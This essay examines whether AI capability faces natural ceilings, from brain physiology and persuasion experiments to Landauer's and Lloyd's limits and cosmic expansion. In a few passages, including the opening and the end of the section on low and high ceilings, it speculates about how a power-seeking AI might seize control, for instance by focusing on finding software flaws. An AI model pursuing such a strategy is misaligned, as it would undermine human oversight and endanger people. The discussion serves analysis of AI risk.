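*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity. Humans face the same chaos, so the outcome of a conflict would depend on which side copes with it better. Unpredictability would still make seizing power risky for an AI, which might delay the attempt or fail. The human response would be just as uncertain.

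### Contests of persuasion and forecasting

Human behaviour may be harder to predict than the weather. According to AI Impacts, brain cells can behave so chaotically that even the most accurate copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. AI Impacts therefore thought it plausible that the ceiling on persuasion was fairly low.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against skilled persuaders. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.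 In another experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, while professional fundraisers increased it by about 7.

AI's advantage in the policy discussions seems to come from quantity. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human speed and length, it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The best humans may therefore be about as good as current AI at choosing what to say in 50 words. This gives AI Impacts' guess some support, though AI outside the experiment doesn't have these limits on speed and length.

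The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI that talked to people regularly might have more lasting influence. The participants were strangers who had signed up for online studies, so Hackenburg and colleagues caution that other people may respond differently.

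In forecasting tournaments, people and AI systems estimate the probability of events such as election results. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the best estimate anyone could make from the available information is p, a forecaster who says q can expect a score of

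p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, given the available information. A forecaster who says 80% has an expected squared error of 0.16, and one who says 70% has an expected squared error of 0.17. Better reasoning can remove only the 0.01 difference. Reducing the remaining 0.16 requires new information that moves the probability closer to 0 or 1.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, averaged 0.081 on its ForecastBench test, where lower scores are better. The best language model scored 0.101. In the Metaculus Cup that summer, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth against mostly human forecasters. These results put AI close to the best humans in 2025, and models have improved since then, but the results don't show how much lower scores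 could go.

### Low and high ceilings

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that superintelligence would have a smaller advantage in long-term tasks, where rules of thumb matter more than detailed predictions. As evidence, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people using narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts replies that good rules of thumb are also hard to find, and that the data may only show that leaders need other qualities, such as charisma. It expects chaos to reduce a superintelligence's advantage, but not to nearly zero.

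More intelligence would add little in noughts and crosses, or in planning delivery routes that are already nearly as short as possible. It would also add little to predictions that depend on information nobody can get, such as the weather on a particular day next year. For weather within the next two or three weeks, computer-assisted forecasters already achieve a good part of the accuracy that seems possible. Chess had much more room for improvement beyond human play, and the same is probably true of mathematics and programming, where reliable checks let AI keep improving. It is probably also true of much of engineering, because engineers choose materials and designs that behave predictably. It is harder to tell how far AI could surpass people at persuasion and political forecasting, because it has only recently reached or passed expert level in them. An AI seeking power could concentrate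 on the tasks where it had the largest advantage, such as finding flaws in software, and avoid plans that depended on how a government would react a year later.

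## Whether the human level is a natural stopping point

Data, experiments and the unpredictability of the world limit what a mind can do, but the nature of minds could also set a limit. People are the most intelligent animals on Earth, perhaps because evolution has already come close to the greatest intelligence possible. If so, AI would level off near the human level even with perfect data.

### What holds brains back

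The human brain seems to be close to some physical limits, which the science writer Douglas Fox surveys in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. The brain packs 86 billion neurons into 1.4 kilograms. It makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of the energy the body burns at rest, or roughly 20 watts.

A larger brain could hold more neurons, but its signals would have to travel further. Thicker axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, would help only a little, because doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster. Wiring also takes up a larger share of bigger brains. These constraints help explain why a cow is no smarter than a mouse, though its brain is over 100 times as large. Primates avoid part of this problem because most of their neurons stay small as their brains grow. A rodent with 86 billion neurons,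 roughly the number in a human brain, would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

Shrinking the neurons further would make them unreliable. A neuron sends a signal when ion channels, protein gates in its membrane, let charged atoms through. Heat opens and closes these gates at random, so the neuron relies on many of them acting together. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his collaborators calculated that axons, the fibres that carry signals, become too noisy to work at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres, because a single gate opening by accident can set off a signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (2007) found that axons wider than 500 nanometres carry signals reliably. Very small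 cells may also lack room for enough mitochondria, the structures that power them, according to calculations in *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*.

Even so, Laughlin doubts that brains face a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He expects each improvement to require more resources than the last.

Most of these limits don't apply to computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the advantages of digital minds over biological ones in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and AI Impacts reprinted the passage as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The table gives his figures, except for those on power and weight.

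| | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each element | About 200 operations a second at most | About 2 billion a second |
| Speed of signals | 120 metres a second at most | Up to 300 million metres a second |
| Largest width at which a signal can cross and return within 10 milliseconds | About 60 centimetres | About 1,000 kilometres |
| Size | 1.4 kilograms, inside a skull | A warehouse or larger |
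| Power | Roughly 20 watts, from food | As much as its owners can supply |

Noise also affects transistors as they shrink, but engineers can switch to a new material or design, whereas evolution has to modify the neurons it already has.

The first row exaggerates how much faster AI could think, since a computer may need many operations to do the work of one neuron. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* considers a ratio of a thousand to one. At that ratio, the computer would still be 10,000 times as fast as a brain by Bostrom's figures, provided it had enough hardware to imitate all the neurons at once. In practice, chips also spend much of their time fetching data from memory.

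Stiefel and Coggan, in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, call today's chip technology a significant and possibly insurmountable barrier to superintelligence, because chips use orders of magnitude more energy than brains. They add that a superintelligence would have to outdo a large population, since people make progress together. But a 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million brains. Even if its chips were 10,000 times less efficient than neurons, it could do the work of 500 brains. Energy may well limit AI, but that limit would fall at the human level only by coincidence.

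### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, has a different reason for thinking that AI can't fundamentally surpass us. He believes that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any other mind could understand. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch* (2022), asked him to defend this view. His argument runs roughly as follows:

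1. The brain is a general-purpose computer. With enough time and memory, it can run any program.
2. Technology can supply the extra time and memory. If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
3. No special hardware could give another mind ideas that people can never grasp. Such hardware would itself be a computer, so an artificial device could do the same job when connected to a human brain.
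4. Human software is not permanently closed to any kind of explanation. People can learn new ways of thinking, as they learn languages.
5. Humans and AI can therefore reach the same explanations, and differ only in speed and memory.

Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a literacy survey, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, such differences come from culture and interests. He gave the analogy of a friend who could learn Mandarin but doesn't want to enough to do the work. Patel then cited identical twins who grew up in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that an unmeasured cause might explain this, such as how adults treat children who look alike. He could be right, but his claim is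 difficult to test if it relies on unknown causes.

The first premise is sound, but it means very little in practice. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion arithmetic steps for each token it writes. A person could do them with pencil and paper, but at one step a second a single token would take more than 6,000 years, and the person might still not understand the text. A commenter on the LessWrong post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* argued that finite memory limits which theories a person can entertain, so a difference in the amount of memory becomes a difference in kind.

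Bostrom calls a system a quality superintelligence if it is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. One way to build one would be to add mental abilities that humans lack. Seeing a room feels easier than solving a geometry problem because the brain has dedicated circuits for the enormous amount of computation that seeing requires. People have no such circuits for engineering, programming or business strategy, so they use slower, general-purpose thinking. An AI that had them might understand a large computer program as easily as a person recognises a face. It might also keep thousands of facts in mind at once, whereas human working memory holds four or five items.

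Deutsch answers this directly with his third premise, since people could in principle add the same circuits to their own brains. But nobody can do that yet. Bostrom allows for it by distinguishing what a mind can do directly from what it can do after inventing better tools or better minds. He thinks humans may have the same indirect reach as a superintelligence if they can eventually build one. Deutsch and Bostrom could therefore disagree about what people can understand this century even if they agree about what people might understand in a million years.

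### Speed and copies

Even if Deutsch is right that AI can never have an idea that a human couldn't also have, speed alone could put AI far ahead. A system that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do a century of human thinking on a problem each year. People might eventually understand all its discoveries, but only long after it had acted on them.

Copying would widen the gap between AI and humans. Genewein and colleagues point out that a copy of an AI includes what the original has learned as well as its code. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. But once developers have trained one AI, they can run as many copies as their computers allow and pause them when there is no work. The copies can also pool what they learn. Bostrom imagines a billion copies synchronising their memories, so that each knows everything the others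 learned in the past hour.

Genewein and colleagues use the word "superintelligence" only for AI that could outperform tens of thousands of human experts working together on one problem for ten years. For 10,000 experts, that is 100,000 years of work. A million copies of an AI that was only as good and as fast as one expert could put in the same number of hours in about five weeks.

Many copies of a human-level AI would not necessarily achieve as much as their number suggests, because some experiments have to wait for earlier ones and identical copies may all make the same mistake. A team of human experts has more varied training and habits. Genewein and colleagues still think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts what large groups of AI systems can do together.

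### Limits in intelligence space

In 2010 Chalmers considered whether humans might be at or near the top of what he calls "intelligence space". He describes several ways this could stop AI at the human level:

- We might already be as intelligent as any system can be.
- We might be at a local peak. More intelligent minds would be possible, but no series of small improvements would lead to them from minds like ours.
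- Our ability to build minds might run out at exactly our own level.

Chalmers calls these "structural obstacles". He reserves "defeaters" for wars, bans and other things that would stop a system from using an ability it has. A structural obstacle would show that a premise of the argument for superintelligence was false, but a defeater would not refute the argument, which assumes that none occurs.

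He finds little reason to believe in any of these obstacles. Evolution produced the human mind only recently, and he thinks it would be surprising if our intelligence happened to be close to an upper limit. The history of the brain supports his view. Gorillas and chimpanzees, whose brains are much smaller, spend up to eight hours a day finding food. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel believes that our ancestors could grow larger brains only because cooking gave them more calories. On her account, brains grew from perhaps 40 billion neurons to 86 billion after people learned to cook. We can infer very little about the greatest possible intelligence from a limit set by the food supply.

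Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* adds that people differ considerably in ability and that evolution is an undirected search. If humans were close to an upper limit, the best mathematicians would probably be only slightly better than average ones.

Chalmers thinks human intelligence is unlikely to be a local peak, a level that no small change could improve on, because minds can vary in an enormous number of ways and at least one of them probably leads to greater intelligence. Engineers can also switch to a completely different design without building the steps in between, whereas in evolution every intermediate animal has to survive.

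Whether progress stops at the human level also depends on how AI is built. Chalmers notes that copying a human brain in software might not get past the human level, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy isn't a more intelligent one. He expects machine learning to be different, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

His argument is strongest against limits that have nothing to do with humans. The speed of light, for example, would be very unlikely to stop AI at exactly the level humans happened to evolve to. But if the limit came from human data, stopping near the human level would not be a coincidence, because the data would tie the limit to that level.

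The neurosurgeon Jeffrey Arle makes a more recent case for a ceiling, which he calls the Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis. An asymptote is the level that a flattening curve approaches. Like the maximum on Hutter's measure, it could be far above the human level, so an asymptotic thesis also has to show that people are already on the flat part of the curve. The limits on neurons can't show this, because they apply only to neurons. Deutsch's universality would be a better basis, since a mind that can already understand everything has no further kinds of understanding to gain. But then only what AI can understand would level off, and AI could still surpass people in speed and numbers.

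### How machines passed the best humans

If the human level were a natural stopping point, machines should have slowed down or stopped when they reached it. Games offer the clearest record. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, on which a beginner scores about 800 and the highest human rating is 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. A program rated about 800 appeared in 1957. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match did not prove that it was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts therefore dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902.

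Progress from beginner to superhuman took 49 years, at an average of about 43 points a year. The top rating then rose by an average of about 47 points a year, reaching 3,558 by July 2020. The comparison is rough because the 1957 rating comes from a graph without a clear source, and modern programs get their ratings mostly from games against each other. Still, these figures show no sign of a pause at the human level.

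Go followed a similar course. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and took another 30 years to reach the level of the best players. In May 2017, a version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the highest-ranked player in the world. By October, the self-taught AlphaGo Zero had won 89 of 100 games against that version, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points.

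Other tasks took less time. AI Impacts (2020) reports that programs for the strategy game StarCraft took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level. Image classifiers went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years.

Machines took decades to cross the range of human skill at chess, which is surprising if all human brains are nearly alike. Some writers on AI have argued that the gap between a dull person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a person, so AI should cross the human range almost at once. Scott Alexander found this convincing at first, but in *where the falling einstein meets the rising mouse* he describes Grace's chess data as strong evidence against it. A slow crossing could easily look like a ceiling. Someone who followed computer chess from 1985 to 1995 would have seen programs improve but still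 fail to beat the world champion.

The record also has a selection effect, because it includes tasks on which machines eventually matched or beat people. A task on which they got permanently stuck would have no crossing time. Games also reveal superhuman ability unusually well, because winning shows who is better even if nobody understands the moves. In image classification, people write the answer key, so a classifier that noticed something they had all missed would be marked wrong.

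Deutsch doubts that we can learn much about general intelligence from success at games. In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview with the Dutch research organisation TNO, he argues that a chess program is almost the opposite of a general intelligence. It maximises the fixed objective it is given and searches billions of possibilities, while a human player considers a few hundred and can explain the choice. Chess programs did become superhuman without learning to do anything else. But language models have since solved open mathematical problems, and the same models can also write software and discuss history, so his contrast fits them less well.

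Results in games therefore can't show that a general AI would surpass people at everything. How an AI learns may matter more than which game it plays. The traditional chess programs didn't need to imitate people, whereas the small language models that learned only from human games stalled far below the best players. A model that only imitates people might pause near their level in other subjects too.

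## How high the physical limits are, from one chip to the universe

If AI doesn't stop near the human level, it will stop somewhere, because every computer is made of matter and runs on energy. In a short note from March 2025, Forethought tried to estimate how far away this limit is, measured in effective compute. It divided the distance into gains from better software, better chips and more chips. Forethought left out regulation and other human constraints, so its figures are estimates of how far AI could go if only physics limited it. It calls the note rough and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

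### Software

The estimate for software compares AI with the human brain. By one common estimate, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, per second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a 30-year-old has learned everything they know with roughly 10²⁴ operations.

Forethought compares this with the 10²⁹ operations it estimated for training an imagined "GPT-6", assuming that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* puts 10²⁹ operations at about 5,000 times GPT-4's training compute. Forethought's note came out a year and a half before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the figure isn't a measurement of that model.

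If the imagined model learned about as much as a person does, it would use 100,000 times as many operations. Software could therefore improve by 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) before AI learned as efficiently as a brain. Forethought adds 4 to 10 OOMs for improvements beyond the brain's efficiency. That makes 9 to 15 OOMs in total, and Forethought uses the midpoint of 12.

It gives several reasons to think software could outperform the brain. People spend only a small part of their lives in concentrated study, often with poor material. Their brains also have to meet the needs of a living body, and people can share what they know only through language.

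These reasons support some improvement, but its size is guesswork. Tom Davidson, who led Forethought's paper on the size of a software explosion, described his method in the comments on the paper's LessWrong version. He interviewed people about ways to improve on the brain, asked them to guess how much each would help, and had others review the results. He agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty is much wider than his range. Davidson had calculated 12 OOMs for the top of the range, but another reader added up the separate guesses and got 14. Davidson accepted the correction but kept 10 in his main results, because the total seemed extremely high to him and he might have counted some gains twice.

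A gain of 12 OOMs would be far larger than any that researchers have confirmed in machine learning. The best-documented case is a hundredfold fall, over three years, in the compute needed to match GPT-2. But this measures only the compute needed to repeat an old result, and better software may do more for the largest models than for small ones. Larger gains have happened elsewhere in computing, where the cost of a transistor fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005.

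Epoch AI uses a much lower ceiling in *GATE* (2025), its model of how AI automation would affect the economy. By default, software in GATE can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as it was at the start of 2025, which is 4 OOMs. Epoch AI calls this number highly speculative and finds anything from 2 to 12 OOMs plausible. It considered three arguments:

- *A theoretical minimum.* A mathematical result suggests that a model could learn a standard image-recognition task with only 40,000 parameters and about 10¹¹ operations. The best model used 4 × 10²¹, so there may be room for 10 OOMs.
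- *The brain.* If today's methods would need about 10³⁶ operations to train an AI that could do all human work, and a brain needs 10²⁴, there is room for 12 OOMs.
- *The trend.* Software has improved by about 4 OOMs since 2014, and Epoch AI thinks there is a better than even chance of another 4.

The default of 4 OOMs matches the third argument, which predicts how long progress will probably last but doesn't identify anything that would stop it there. The two arguments about where the limit lies give 10 and 12 OOMs, so Epoch AI and Forethought disagree less than it appears from their headline figures. Neither argument is strong, because no known algorithm comes close to the theoretical minimum for images, and nobody knows whether silicon chips can run whatever makes brains learn so efficiently.

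A more basic doubt is whether software efficiency can keep growing this way. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects claims that training efficiency has been improving exponentially, arguing that many of the gains are optimisations for a particular model size and type of hardware, which always have a limit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that almost all the evidence points to very fast progress, but that most of that progress may come from better training data. If so, the limit on software efficiency depends partly on how good training data can get, and it might be lower if Hartmann's argument about human data is right.

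Estimates of how fast AI could progress also differ, which affects how soon it would reach a ceiling but not how high the ceiling is. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, puts the fastest possible progress at about 100 times the recent pace. A scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has AI research speeding up as much as a millionfold.

### Chips and Landauer's limit

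Forethought measures chips by how many operations they perform per joule of energy. The best chips performed about 10¹³ when it wrote the note. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that the present design, based on silicon transistors, could become about 200 times as efficient, a gain of a little over 2 orders of magnitude.

The limit on operations per joule depends on how precise the numbers are. Epoch AI puts the limit of the present design at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for 4-bit numbers and 3 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit numbers, because it assumes that energy use rises with the square of the number of bits. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts. This is 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, about 1/200 of the 16-bit limit.

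A different design could go further, up to a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer found in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. Before the erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is always 0, so the memory has one possible state where it used to have two. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow disorder to disappear, so it has to move into the surroundings as heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and one joule can pay for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

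Ordinary arithmetic erases information. If a circuit adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the answer, nobody can tell from the 8 whether the inputs were 3 and 5 or 2 and 6. Forethought assumes that each operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, which loses 8 bits. It rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. That is 3 million times the efficiency of today's chips, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

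Landauer's limit is well-established physics, but the figure of 10 bits erased per operation is optimistic. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes hundreds of logic gates in a conventional chip, and most of them discard information. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, the room for improvement would shrink from 6.5 OOMs to 4.5.

If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, it performs 5 × 10¹³ per joule, only five times as many as the best chips. Stiefel and Coggan put the brain ahead by orders of magnitude. The size of the gap depends largely on how many operations the brain is assumed to perform, which neuroscientists can't measure directly. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the brain is almost six orders of magnitude below Landauer's limit, so its efficiency doesn't show where chips must stop improving.

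The minimum heat is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 3 kelvins, near the temperature of deep space, could erase 100 times as many bits per joule as one at room temperature. Cooling the computer wouldn't help on Earth, where a refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the computer saved. It might help in space, but cold objects give off heat very slowly, so the computer would need enormous radiators.

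### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, but a computer can in principle calculate without erasing anything. A step is reversible if its output determines its input. For example, a circuit that adds 3 and 5 and outputs both the 8 and the 3 has erased nothing, because subtracting 3 from 8 recovers the 5.

The obvious problem is that leftover numbers fill the memory, and clearing them would be an erasure. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett found a way around this:

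1. Run the calculation with reversible steps and keep all the intermediate results.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the calculation backwards, which returns everything except the copy to its starting state.

Only the answer is left to erase, once nobody needs it. For a calculation with a trillion steps and a 1,000-bit answer, the minimum number of erasures falls from trillions to 1,000.

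Bennett's method for reversible computing roughly doubles the number of steps and needs memory for the intermediate results. Reversible circuits also lose less energy per step only if they run more slowly. At a tenth of the speed, a circuit might lose a tenth of the energy per step, but it would take ten times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time. The number of chips would then become the limit instead of the supply of energy. Heat also causes errors, and correcting an error erases information.

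Engineers have built small reversible circuits, but none can compete with an ordinary AI chip. Forethought mentions that reversible computing could raise the ceiling above 6 orders of magnitude but doesn't estimate by how much.

### Inward and outward growth

Better software and better chips both get more out of the same matter, which Hutter calls an inward explosion. It ends when the matter has become "computronium", the best possible computer per unit of matter. In an outward explosion, computers stay equally efficient, but more matter is turned into them until no accessible matter is left. Technology currently grows in both ways, since companies build more computers as well as faster ones.

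Hutter thinks outward growth is the threat to people, because they would have to compete with the machines for resources and could probably only flee. To him, inward growth is just interesting to watch from outside. I think he is too relaxed about it, since an AI that gets smarter on a fixed number of chips can still act on the world around it. Hutter also thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible without more computing power, even if algorithms improve. Forethought, however, sees twice as much room for growth in software as in chip technology.

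Forethought's estimate for outward growth starts with the electricity AI uses. In early 2025, data centres used 1–1.5% of the world's electricity and AI accounted for 10–20% of that, so AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the total. Forethought thinks this share could rise a hundredfold, to 10–30%. Solar power on Earth could also increase the economy's total energy supply by a factor of about 3,000. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy, or 5.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more.

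The 3,000-fold increase is an extreme case. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the increase would raise that to about 6 × 10¹⁶ watts. That is a third of the sunlight that strikes the planet, and using it would leave little for forests and crops.

The Sun emits about two billion times as much light as the Earth receives. Collectors in orbit around the Sun could in principle capture nearly all of it, which adds another 9 orders of magnitude. Astronomers know the Sun's output precisely, so this number is much more certain than the one for software. It is uncertain whether anybody could build the collectors or would want to.

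| Source of growth | Room for growth | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 OOMs | 12 OOMs |
| Chip technology, up to Landauer's limit | 6 OOMs | 18 OOMs |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 OOMs | 23 OOMs |
| More chips, with all the Sun's energy | 9 more OOMs | 32 OOMs |

Forethought rounds down twice in these figures, which removes about one order of magnitude, but this hardly matters because the estimate for software alone ranges from 9 to 15 orders of magnitude.

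Epoch AI gets a similar result for hardware on Earth by a different method. To limit how much computers heat the planet, it caps their energy use at 1% of the heat the Earth gives off, or 5 × 10²² joules a year. With the best chips of the present design, this allows 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. When Epoch AI set these values, all the world's AI hardware could perform at most about 3 × 10²⁹ a year, which leaves room for almost 9 OOMs of growth. Forethought's figures for the same kind of chip, a factor of 200 times a factor of 300,000, come to nearly 8. Epoch AI's range for the limit is wide, from 8 × 10³⁴ to 5 × 10⁴¹ operations a year.

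A pessimistic estimate could combine the bottom of Epoch AI's range for software, the limit of today's chip design, and a hundredfold rise in AI's share of electricity with no new energy sources. Each would contribute 2 OOMs, increasing effective compute a millionfold in total. Money and power supplies may well stop growth before that point this decade, but they are not physical limits.

### Lloyd's limits

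Landauer's limit concerns the energy that a computer turns into heat. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd worked out how fast a computer could run given all the energy it contains. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change from one state to a clearly different one, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. It can therefore perform no more than

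2E / πħ

operations a second. A reversible computer could reuse the energy for the next operation, so the formula limits speed but not the total number of operations.

Lloyd applied it to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop". By E = mc², a kilogram contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. HPCwire (2000) reports a resulting speed of 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Science News' *Going to digital extremes* compares this with 10¹³ for the best chips of the time. It adds that the fastest design is particularly impractical, because the computer would convert all its mass into energy in a single run. A 20-megaton bomb releases about the same amount of energy.

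In 2002 Lloyd extended the calculation to the observable universe and found that it can have performed no more than about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang.

Lloyd's limits are much higher than Forethought's. If computers used all the Sun's light and reached 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, they would perform about 10⁴⁶ operations a second, tens of thousands of times fewer than Lloyd's limit for a single kilogram of matter. The comparison is loose, because one multiplication may take a thousand of the elementary steps that Lloyd counts. But it shows that 32 OOMs is a limit for ordinary, irreversible computers around one star, and that known physics allows more. Lloyd's limits are based only on what the laws of nature allow, and nobody has any idea how to build a computer that comes close to them.

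### Growth at the speed of light

An AI that had used up the Sun's energy could spread to other stars, but not to all the stars we can see, because the accelerating expansion of the universe is moving distant galaxies out of reach. In "The Edges of Our Universe" (2021), Toby Ord calculated that a spacecraft leaving now at the speed of light could reach only galaxies currently within about 16.5 billion light years. We can see galaxies that are now about 46 billion light years away, so the reachable region is only about 5% of the volume we can observe, and it shrinks by about one part in five billion every year.

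Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated in 2013 that a civilisation could reach about 4 billion galaxies with probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light, or about 100 million with probes at half the speed of light. They calculated that six hours of the Sun's output could launch the probes. If an average galaxy shines as brightly as 10 billion Suns, 4 billion galaxies would add almost 20 orders of magnitude to Forethought's 32.

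Resources on this scale would arrive slowly. Hutter points out that only the speed of light limits how fast an outward explosion can spread, and this is enough to rule out exponential growth over long distances. After t years, an AI that started from one place can have reached nothing further than t light years away. If c is the speed of light and each unit of volume contains resources ρ, the total within reach is at most

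R(t) = (4/3)πρc³t³

The resources grow with the cube of time, so doubling the time multiplies them by eight. Their percentage growth rate is 3/t, where t is the time in years, so it can be at most 3% a year after 100 years and 0.3% a year after 1,000. Exponential growth needs a constant percentage rate, so it always overtakes the cubic limit eventually.

Suppose an AI starts with one star and doubles its resources every century. Near the Sun there are about four stars in every 1,000 cubic light years. If that density held everywhere, the AI would reach the cubic limit after slightly less than 2,900 years, when it had about 400 million stars, less than half a percent of those in the Milky Way. It would reach the limit sooner than this because the Milky Way is a disc and the stars thin out above and below it.

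Faster growth would hit the limit almost at once. An AI that started with the resources of one Sun and doubled them every year would need those of 18 Suns by the time its first probe could reach the nearest star, 4.2 light years away. Exponential growth in the number of computers would therefore end at about the scale of the solar system. Better software and chips could keep effective compute growing exponentially until they reached their own limits.

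Cosmic expansion eventually stops even cubic growth, because no new galaxies come within reach. Resources would then hit a true ceiling, but growth up to that point would look very different from a logistic curve. Exponential growth could end within centuries, and the slower growth after it could last for billions of years.

### From compute to capability

None of these figures measures what AI could do with the compute. DeepMind's formula for a language model's loss, or prediction error, shows how quickly the returns diminish. When developers divide their compute C sensibly between larger models and more data, it becomes roughly

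loss = E + a/C^0.15

where a is a constant and E is the part that no model can remove. A relationship like this is a power law. Halving the removable part takes roughly 100 times as much compute, and so does halving it again. Each further halving costs the same multiple, however large the bill has already become.

DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about 6 × 10²³ operations. Its predicted loss was 1.94, of which E was 1.69, so the removable part was 0.25. If there were enough text, 12 more OOMs of compute would halve that part six times, to about 0.004. Even infinite compute could remove only that last 0.004, so the 20 OOMs between 12 and 32 would barely lower the loss.

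The loss makes the problem look worse than it is. Even a perfect predictor of human text would score 1.69, so the loss can't fall below that, and a small fall in the loss can come with a large rise in ability. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, and nobody has tested it anywhere near 12 orders of magnitude beyond today's models.

*GATE* uses a different measure, the share of economically useful tasks that AI can do. In the middle of its range, every tenfold increase in effective training compute adds the same share. By default, it takes about 6 OOMs to go from 20% of tasks to all of them, or around 13% of tasks per OOM. AI can do every task at 3 × 10³⁶ operations, about 11 OOMs above the largest training run at the start of 2025, though *GATE*'s range for this requirement runs from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. The measure stops at 100%, although AI might keep improving. Epoch AI warns that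 *GATE* probably makes poor predictions near that point and beyond it.

Using more compute to run a model, for instance by letting it reason for longer, helps even less per OOM. In GATE, 2 OOMs of extra compute for running a model improve performance as much as 1 OOM of extra training compute, and this works for only about 5 OOMs.

The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 gives a rough sense of scale for Forethought's totals. GPT-2, from 2019, often became incoherent within a few paragraphs, while GPT-4, from 2023, passed many professional exams. A comment under *A compute based framework for thinking about the future of AI* puts the gap between them at about 4 OOMs. At that size, 12 OOMs would be three more such steps, and 32 would be eight. But software also improved between the two models. If it added 0.4 OOMs a year, the whole step was about 5.6 OOMs of effective compute, so 12 OOMs would be only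 about two steps and 32 fewer than six.

Even two or three more steps of that size could take AI far past the human level, since current models already solve some problems mathematicians couldn't. But if each step takes 4 orders of magnitude more resources, a factor of 10³² allows only eight. Capability could also level off with nearly all the resources unused. If the last step came entirely from capturing more energy, an AI that had taken seven steps would be using one ten-thousandth of the energy available to it, and it might never take the eighth if the benefit wasn't worth using 10,000 times as much energy.

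Progress could also slow early because a ceiling may reduce growth long before AI gets near it. GATE assumes that the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to the number of OOMs left before the ceiling. If the ceiling is 4 OOMs above the starting point, the limit alone would halve the growth rate after 2 OOMs, when software had reached only 1% of its maximum efficiency. On a logistic curve, growth at 1% of the ceiling would be only 1% slower than at the start. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

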